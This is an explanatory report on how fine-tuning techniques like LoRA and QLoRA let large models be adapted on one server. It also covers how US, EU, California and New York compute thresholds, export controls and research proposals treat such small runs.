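# Fine-tuning on small clusters and the limits of oversight based on cluster size and interconnect

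## How a trained model is adapted, and why large training runs need fast networks

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model. It usually takes far less data and far fewer chips than the original training. Some AI governance schemes for finding or limiting dangerous development target large clusters of chips connected by fast networks, so they could miss a fine-tuning run, which may need only a single server.

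One of the speed tests in MLPerf Training, a suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, shows how small a fine-tuning run can be. It starts from Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Meta released for download in 2023. The model is fine-tuned to summarise government reports until its error, measured as cross-entropy loss, falls to 0.925 (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). In November 2025 the cloud company Nebius needed 9.55 minutes for this on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, according to its *MLPerf® Training v5.1*. At the $8.50 per chip-hour listed in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, the timed part of the run would cost about $11. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes the same task on eight AMD MI355X chips, and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell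 Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* lists a time of 8.27 minutes for them. The task is narrow, and giving the model a substantial new skill would probably take more data and more time.

### Pretraining and adaptation

Developers train a language model in phases. In pretraining, they feed it trillions of words from books, articles and websites, and it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. The next phase is fine-tuning, which MLCommons' *Introduction to MLPerf Training* describes as further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or domain. Adaptation is a broader term for any further training of an already trained model, from a ten-minute fine-tune to a reinforcement-learning run of several weeks. The model an adaptation starts from is its base model. If the developer has published the base model's parameters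 for anyone to download, it is an open-weight model, and anyone with the hardware can run or adapt it.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y, and trains the model to maximise a score. The score is the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer so far, over all tokens in all pairs. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the score would change if each parameter were increased slightly. The step then adjusts the parameters slightly to increase the score.

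In reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the model generates its own answers, often several per prompt, rather than learning to copy written ones. A grader then scores them. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical result or runs generated code against tests, or a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

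In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Most often, the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts, and the student goes through supervised fine-tuning on them. A developer who can also see the teacher's probability for every possible next token can train the student to match those probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone. The teacher's developer has already paid for the expensive part, which is building the teacher.

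### LoRA and QLoRA

Supervised fine-tuning, RL post-training and distillation differ in where the training signal comes from. How many parameters to change is a separate choice, and much of the hardware cost depends on it. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the base model. Most of those parameters are in large matrices, so it replaces each matrix W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W.

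Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, rests on a guess about ΔW. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, which means that a few independent directions are enough to describe it. They therefore wrote the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W + ΔW = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training leaves W frozen and adjusts only A and B. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + BAx. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model.

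GPT-3, the largest model in their experiments, has matrices with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers each. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the whole model's trainable parameters by a factor of about 10,000 and the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training also takes less memory, because the usual optimisers keep several extra numbers for every parameter they update, and frozen parameters need none. When training ends, the developer can multiply B by A and add the result to W. The merged model is the same size as the base model and runs at the same speed.

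LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as r rises towards the full rank of W, so the open question is how low r can be for a given task. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough, but they tested this on classifying text, summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries, which are undemanding tasks by present standards.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) uses the same formula as LoRA but stores the frozen matrix W at about 4 bits per parameter, where LoRA normally uses 16. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so QLoRA uses a number format, NormalFloat4, whose values suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to have. Small blocks of weights share a scaling constant, and QLoRA compresses those constants as well. During training, gradients pass back through the frozen 4-bit matrices to reach A and B, but only A and B change. This let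 Dettmers fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. Snowflake used a similar method, LoRA with 8-bit weights, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly six times the size of Llama 2 70B, on one server with eight H100 chips.

### Why pretraining needs a fast network

A node is one server, usually with eight AI chips on a shared baseboard and direct links between them, which NVIDIA sells as NVLink. Data travels between nodes through network cards, cables and switches. A high-bandwidth fabric is a specialised network that joins many nodes so that they can train one model together. It runs on InfiniBand, a networking standard for supercomputers, or on a fast form of Ethernet. Nebius rents out B200 chips in installations ranging from a single node to a thousand chips, and connects its clusters with "non-blocking" InfiniBand, which lets every node send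 at full speed at the same time. A small cluster means one to a few nodes, up to about 64 chips, on ordinary data-center networking.

Pretraining depends on the network because of how thousands of chips share the work. In data parallelism, the basic method, N groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and each group computes a gradient gᵢ on a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients over the network, g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N, and all make the same update. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart into N separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. In the standard method, the exchange happens at every step, and the next step has to wait for it. Each gradient has one value per parameter, so for a 70-billion-parameter model it takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

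Training a model too large for one chip adds further traffic. Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B using PyTorch FSDP* describes a scheme in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters. Before computing a block of layers, a chip gathers the missing slices from the others. After computing gradients, the chips average them, and each keeps the part for its own slice. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, which then exchange partial results within every layer. Engineers usually keep that traffic inside a node, where the links are much faster than between nodes.

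How much faster the links inside a node are than the network between nodes depends on the generation of hardware. For H100 servers, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the speed inside the node, and Cisco's statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) gives the speed of a current network between nodes. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) compares NVIDIA's two latest rack systems, in which direct links join 72 chips instead of eight. NVIDIA says the newer system, Vera Rubin, is "now in full production."

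| System | Direct links, per chip | Network between nodes or racks, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | 900 GB/s | 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra rack (72 chips) | 1,800 GB/s | 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin rack (72 chips) | 3,600 GB/s | 1,600 Gb/s, or 200 GB/s |

Manufacturers quote direct links in bytes and networks in bits. A byte is eight bits, so the gap looks smaller than it is. On these figures, the direct links are 18 times faster than the networks in every generation. The true ratio is probably closer to nine, because the NVLink figure adds both directions of traffic, while network speeds usually count only one. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* notes this two-way counting for Vera Rubin.

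Even a very good network slows training somewhat. The cloud company CoreWeave, in its own statement to MLCommons, reported training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times the chips gave 2.7 times the speed, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear". Cisco reported that its clusters achieved 76 to 80% of the ideal gain when it doubled the number of chips. Some of the loss may have other causes, such as the larger batches that big clusters tend to use. Still, azinheidarshenas (2026), in *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*, writes that communication overhead and system stability dominate training performance in Microsoft's run on 8,192 chips. All of these are sellers' accounts of their own systems, and the benchmarks cover only a short stretch of real pretraining.

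A fast network lets a training run finish sooner by spreading the work across many chips. On the Llama 3.1 405B pretraining benchmark, the server maker HPE reported 475 minutes for a single 72-chip rack before it tuned the settings, and CoreWeave reported 9.77 minutes for 4,096 chips of the same type. The HPE system took almost fifty times as long but used roughly the same total chip time, about 34,000 chip-minutes against CoreWeave's 40,000. That wait is tolerable for a benchmark, but a pretraining run that would keep 10,000 chips busy for 100 days would occupy one eight-chip server for more than 300 years at the same efficiency.

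Adaptation seldom reaches this limit because there is much less work to divide. NVIDIA's smallest entry for the Llama 2 70B fine-tuning test used eight chips, compared with 256 chips on InfiniBand for Llama 3.1 405B pretraining. On the most recent hardware in that fine-tuning test, the whole 70-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip. NVIDIA points out that this removes the need to pass parts of the model's computation between chips. The documentation for Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer, has two tutorials on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The pretraining tutorial uses several nodes, while the fine-tuning tutorial uses a single chip. Extra nodes shorten an adaptation run but are not required. Nebius cut its time from 9.55 minutes to 3.10 by using 32 chips.

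### The inference behind interconnect-based oversight

Interconnect-based oversight uses the size of a cluster or the speed of its network to decide what to report, inspect or restrict. It assumes that dangerous capability needs large training runs, that large runs need fast networks, and that clusters with such networks are few and easy to find. If all three hold, a regulator can watch a small number of sites and leave everyone else alone, which is a large part of the appeal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls the control of computing power "a blunt instrument", citing American restrictions on the sale of a broad range of high-end chips to China. It looks for ways to confine such measures to the chips and clusters that matter.

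Pretraining the most capable AI systems has taken very large amounts of computing power. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives this as the reason people proposed controlling computing power as a way to govern AI.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that fast links between chips are crucial to data and tensor parallelism, and that nearly all large runs use data-center chips that have them. It acknowledges that large-scale training over slow links may be possible, but says it would be substantially slower and more expensive. Some proposals would use this dependence on fast links to restrict training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests dividing chips into small pods and capping the bandwidth between pods so that they could not share gradients fast enough for data-parallel training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute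 Governance* (2025) discusses a related "fixed set" approach, which limits how many chips can communicate during a run.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI supercomputers as tens of thousands of chips connected by high-bandwidth networks and drawing up to dozens of megawatts. It calls them "highly detectable and thereby governable", but adds in a note that spreading training over many data centers might undermine this.

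Synchronised training may also be detectable from a site's electricity use, because power draw rises and falls as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that looks for this pattern. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a 1% false alarm rate and at least two meter readings a second. An operator who varied the amount of work per step to an extreme degree could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. The method needs a meter at the site, so it can only check clusters that are already known.

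## What rules and proposals say about cluster size and interconnect

The United States has twice set rules with thresholds for interconnect speed. Export controls of October 2022 applied to powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. An executive order of October 2023 required the owners of very large clusters to report them if the network ran at over 100 gigabits a second. The government removed the chips' speed threshold after a year and revoked the order in January 2025. The main AI laws of the European Union and California use thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of the network. Some proposals would restrict links between chips again or set a far lower threshold for cluster size.

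### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, had to describe their training plans, their protection of the trained parameters and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential "large-scale computing cluster" had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they used the cluster for.

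Commerce was to set the thresholds, and the order supplied interim ones. For models, the threshold was more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations of training. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, roughly what one eight-chip H100 server performs in a year. A cluster had to meet three conditions:

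- Its machines sat together in a single data center.
- Data-center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively", so two machines with no direct link still belonged to the same cluster if a chain of such links joined them.
- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ operations per second.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would meet the speed condition. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify a number format, which left the threshold uncertain by a factor of two. A small cluster of 64 chips falls short by a factor of several hundred or more in either format.

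A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40% of its maximum, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models. The government would therefore have learned from cluster reports who could train a reportable model within about a month, even if they had announced no plan to do so.

The network condition probably excluded few clusters of this size. H100 servers commonly have 400 Gbit/s of network capacity per chip, four times the cut-off. Ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet did not qualify, because the order required more than 100 Gbit/s, but few owners would put 100,000 AI chips on a network that slow. The condition mattered more as part of the definition of a cluster, because without it an owner could not tell whether a building full of unrelated servers counted as one cluster or thousands.

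The order addressed adaptation through its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous capabilities as well as models that already had them. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. The developer of a base model therefore had to consider how other people might modify it.

The order was less clear about people who fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained. Its interim threshold applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. A copy of such a model with an hour of fine-tuning added meets that description if the base model's training counts, but the order did not say whether the person doing the fine-tuning had to count it.

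Under a separate part of the order, Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own test, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met all three conditions above. The interim test would not have covered a customer who spread the same amount of training over several smaller clusters.

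### Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal

On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). A company would report activities planned for the next six months and then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce wanted the information partly to judge whether the defense industry could rely on the models. It also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state actors using them to develop weapons.

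The proposal raised the cluster test's network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines sit in a single data center. The higher threshold would have exempted clusters on 200 Gbit/s networks, but the usual H100 installations would still have exceeded it. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings would have fallen outside the 2023 wording if Commerce measured computing speed on 16-bit numbers. Under the 2024 wording, the two groups would have counted as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. Commerce did not explain either change.

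Commerce also clarified how to count operations. Its proposal excluded the higher speeds that chip makers sometimes quote using "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations where some of the numbers are zero. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but still didn't specify a number format.

The proposal covered fine-tuning more explicitly than the order did. It defined training as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback during fine-tuning as an example. It required reporting for "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning runs of that size. Under this wording, operations that someone else had already used to train the base model did not count toward the threshold. Commerce left models trained on biological data, which had a much lower threshold,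 to a separate survey.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. The legal definitions covered individuals as well as companies, and "company" included universities and any other organised group of people, so only the thresholds kept small developers out of the system.

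President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The reporting rule, which was meant to carry out the order, was still a proposal at that point.

### The interconnect limit in the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had already tried a different kind of network limit, which applied to the chip itself. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for advanced computing chips, numbered 3A090, to the list of controlled goods. Exporters needed a license to send these chips to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one. It wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

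A chip had to meet two thresholds to fall under 3A090. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performed 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers reached this threshold. The second was for the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s or more, counting traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs except connections to volatile memory.

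eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* explains that the transfer test relied on large clusters needing fast links. A chip with slow links could still be useful on its own or in a small server, so in principle the test let the bureau restrict large-scale training without stopping all sales of fast processors.

NVIDIA soon had a chip for the Chinese market, the A800, that exceeded the processing limit but stayed under the transfer limit. It exchanged data at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for NVIDIA's A100, and its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The 2022 rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, but NVIDIA said nobody could do this with the A800.

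A less demanding entry for weaker chips, 3A991.p, covered any chip that met either of two thresholds. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists the thresholds as at least 8 TOPS of processing performance or a transfer rate of at least 150 GB/s, so a fast processor was covered even if its links were slowed. But the entry's controls applied to a small group of countries under anti-terrorism restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea, and did not stop ordinary sales to China.

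In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote entry 3A090 because it had learned that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new entry used total processing performance, which is close to the old processing measure but more clearly defined, and performance density. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

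| Entry | Total processing performance | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090, October 2022 | 4,800 or more, on the older measure | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more |
| 3A090.a, October 2023 | 4,800 or more | None |
| 3A090.a, October 2023 (alternative) | 1,600 or more | Density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, October 2023 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density of 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, October 2023 (alternative) | 1,600 or more | Density of 3.2 to below 5.92 |

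The A100 scores about 4,990 on processing performance, and the A800 has essentially the same processor, so both chips were over the limit once the transfer rate no longer mattered. The density condition addressed another way around the rule, buying a larger number of smaller chips that together matched the restricted ones. A chip that scored 1,600 would come under 3A090.a if its silicon measured about 270 square millimetres or less.

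The bureau's document is inconsistent about the transfer rate. The bureau told a commenter who asked for a clearer definition that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, but the document's later description of that entry contains no transfer rate. Two law firms read the change as a removal. Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* lists the transfer rate among the parts the bureau deleted, and Baker McKenzie describes the deletion of "interconnect bandwidth" and the addition of performance density as measures against workarounds.

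Networks had a minor role in a related control on supercomputers. The control restricted exports intended for a Chinese system that could perform 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. When a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect affected the definition, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of processor cores in one place on a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. It said that computers linked over long distances through the internet did not count. The bureau was describing a typical supercomputer and set no minimum network speed.

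A test for whole systems is harder for a seller to apply than a test for chips. Another commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could start below the supercomputer threshold and quietly upgrade later with equipment from other suppliers. The bureau replied that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to its list of restricted organisations. It did not expect exporters to collect a statement from every computer user in China, but they had to look into warning signs.

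In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its treatment of some chips that 3A090 still covers. Its new rule allows case-by-case review of certain exports to China and Macau if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory. The NVIDIA H200 and AMD MI325X qualify for this review, subject to security requirements, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 has 900 GB/s of direct links to other chips, 50% above the 2022 limit.

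None of these versions of 3A090 distinguishes adaptation from pretraining. The rule applies even to a single controlled chip, so an exporter may need a license for one server that the buyer intends to use only for fine-tuning. A buyer may also avoid importing anything by using cloud computers in other countries, a concern one commenter raised about Chinese users in the 2022 consultation. The bureau shared the concern and asked cloud companies to comment on possible further rules, including checks on customers' identities.

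### Laws that count training compute

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, wherever the training takes place. This total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These obligations began to apply in August 2025.

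The Commission's July 2025 guidelines include a separate test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

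The one-third threshold is high for a large base model. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so a modifier would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it, which is more than the Act's threshold for an entire model. The effect of a fine-tuning run also depends on who carries it out. If the original developer does it before release, all of the run's compute counts toward the model's total, but another company becomes a provider only if its run passes one third of the original model's training compute.

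California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would cross the threshold, although neither run would alone.

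The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether someone who fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model must count the compute used in the original training. If so, a few minutes of fine-tuning on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would produce a frontier model. Even then, the law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company or an individual would have fewer obligations.

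New York's RAISE Act originally went further on distillation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A threshold based on operations alone could miss the distilled model, because training it may take only a small fraction of the compute used for the original. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, and its final wording on distillation may differ from the June 2025 version.

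### Proposals to limit links, inspect chips and ban large runs

Some researchers want the chips themselves to enforce a limit on cluster size. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes a "fixed set" design, in which each chip would exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, which it would recognise by cryptographic checks. Links to chips outside the group would be slow. A buyer could use the chips normally within the group but could not easily combine many groups into a supercomputer. The RAND researchers suggested that chips with this design could be exempted from 3A090.

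The fixed set has the same purpose as the 2022 transfer limit, but it leaves the fast links inside the set intact. Under that limit, the A800 had slower links to every other chip, including those in its own server. With a fixed set, a fine-tuning run that fits within the set would lose no speed. The design is not meant to identify or prevent such runs.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes inspecting training instead of restricting it. Chips in data centers would occasionally record a short cryptographic fingerprint of the model parameters in their memory, and the developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that every fingerprint matched a declared run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. Governments would also need to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could hide a stock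 of them.

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends on the size of the run they want to find. If a secret run occupies a fraction f of the chips and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one chip from the run is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a run on 1% of the chips, inspecting 300 chips gives a chance of about 95%. Fine-tuning would leave the same kind of fingerprint as pretraining, but usually on fewer chips and for a shorter time.

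In 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted a much stricter international agreement. It would put every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips under international monitoring. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips, whereas the threshold in the American executive order was about 100,000. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, so a developer who started from an existing model would not get the full allowance for training a new one.

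No government has adopted the fixed set, Shavit's inspections or the MIRI draft.

### Clusters, single runs and cumulative compute

The rules and proposals differ most in what they count. A cluster rule applies to the machines whether or not anyone trains a model on them. A single-run rule counts each training run separately, so a short fine-tune counts as small even when its base model is very large. A cumulative rule adds earlier training to the total, though the laws differ on whether this applies when a different developer does the fine-tuning. The export rule on 3A090 falls outside these categories because it assesses individual chips.

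| What the text counts | Text | Main threshold | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | 10²⁰ operations/s, over 100 Gbit/s, one data center | Revoked January 2025 |
| Clusters | Commerce's 2024 proposal, cluster reports | Over 10²⁰ operations/s, over 300 Gbit/s | Lapsed with the order |
| Clusters | RAND's fixed set | Size of the approved group | Proposal |
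| Clusters | MIRI draft, monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |
| Single runs | Commerce's 2024 proposal, model reports | 10²⁶ operations in one run | Lapsed with the order |
| Single runs | Shavit's inspections | Depends on the sample | Proposal |
| Single runs | MIRI draft, post-training ceiling | 10²³ FLOP | Proposal |
| Cumulative compute | Executive Order 14110, model reports | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked January 2025 |
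| Cumulative compute | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP; one third of the original for another company's changes | In force |
| Cumulative compute | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | In force |
| Cumulative compute | New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect January 2027 |

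## What an adaptation run needs in memory, network traffic and compute

One server with eight H100 chips can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in under four hours. The same server would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Both figures come from simple arithmetic, which agrees well with published measurements of supervised fine-tuning but can underestimate the length of an RL post-training run by a factor of hundreds.

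The worked example uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70.6 billion parameters in 80 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Suppose that a developer trains it on sequences of 4,096 tokens and that each node processes 64 sequences, or 262,144 tokens, per step. Suppose also that each H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second on 16-bit numbers. LoRA has rank 16 and covers every matrix in every layer. The nodes exchange data at 10 Gbit/s, a tenth of the cut-off in Executive Order 14110.

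### Memory for weights, gradients and the optimiser

Full fine-tuning has to keep much more than the model itself in memory. Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which maintains two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients g and one of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose influence. At each step, Adam changes each parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v, so a parameter moves further when its gradients keep the same sign.

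*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, counts 16 bytes per parameter for this method. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) divides the other 12 bytes into 8 for the two averages and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight that keeps training stable. The total for the example model is 1,129 gigabytes.

With LoRA, the frozen weights take 141 GB at 2 bytes each. Only the small added matrices need the full 16 bytes per parameter, and their 207 million parameters add 3.3 GB. QLoRA reduces the frozen layers to about 34 GB. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back usually stay at 16 bits and take another 4 GB. With the added matrices, the total is a little over 40 GB.

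Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chips use to compute gradients. A developer can save only the input to each layer and recompute the rest later. This takes 8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 layers, or 1.3 MB per token, and 5.4 GB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The node can process sequences one at a time and add up their gradients, so using more sequences per step does not require more memory for activations.

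The largest open-weight models are mostly mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many parallel blocks, or experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32.6 billion for any one token (Jiang, 2026, *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*). Memory still has to hold all 1.04 trillion, because the next token may go to different experts.

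The table gives the smallest number of eight-chip nodes whose chips can hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state, ignoring activations. For LoRA it counts only the frozen weights. The B300 row assumes about 270 GB per chip, the figure given in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026). AMD says its competing MI355X has slightly more, 288 GiB per chip.

| Node | Memory on its chips | Llama 3.1 70B, full (1.13 TB) | Kimi K2, full (16.6 TB) | Kimi K2, LoRA on 16-bit weights (2.1 TB) |
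|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 2 nodes | 26 nodes | 4 nodes |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 2 nodes | 15 nodes | 2 nodes |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | 1 node | 12 nodes | 2 nodes |
| B300 | about 2,160 GB | 1 node | 8 nodes | 1 node |

Full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1 GB more memory than a single H200 node has. It fits on a B200 node with 300 GB to spare. LoRA on the same model needs two H100 chips, and QLoRA needs one.

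Jiang gives a minimum of 288 A100 chips with 80 GB each for full-parameter RL on Kimi K2, with 256 for training and 32 for generating answers. The training chips have 20.5 TB of memory in total, which is consistent with 16.6 TB of stored state plus activations. A system of 288 chips is well beyond a small cluster. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full-parameter post-training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, also on a large specialised system, and lists severe memory pressure and network delays among the difficulties.

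Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits reduces Kimi K2 to about 520 GB, less than the memory of one H100 node. *Orbit*, RL post-training software from Sphere AI Lab at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trains small added matrices on top of such compressed weights. The lab says it has used Orbit for stable runs on Kimi-K2.6 (about 1 trillion parameters) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (about 1.6 trillion), each on one node of eight B200 chips.

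These minimum figures can be too low. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights should take 47 GB on each of eight chips. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* reports about 110 GB per chip once the training software had loaded them, and the team had to halve this before the run would fit. The added matrices can also be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, because every expert has its own. According to Jiang's slides, a rank-32 LoRA update for Kimi K2 has 32 billion parameters, which would take another 512 GB at 16 bytes each. Developers can reduce this by sharing parts of the added matrices among experts or by adapting fewer matrices.

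### Keeping the model in ordinary memory

A server also has ordinary memory attached to its main processor. It is slower than the memory on an AI chip but much cheaper per gigabyte, and a large server may have 2 to 4 TB of it. If only the optimiser state (12 bytes per parameter) were moved there, the example model would need 282 GB on the chips, so even one H100 node could do full fine-tuning.

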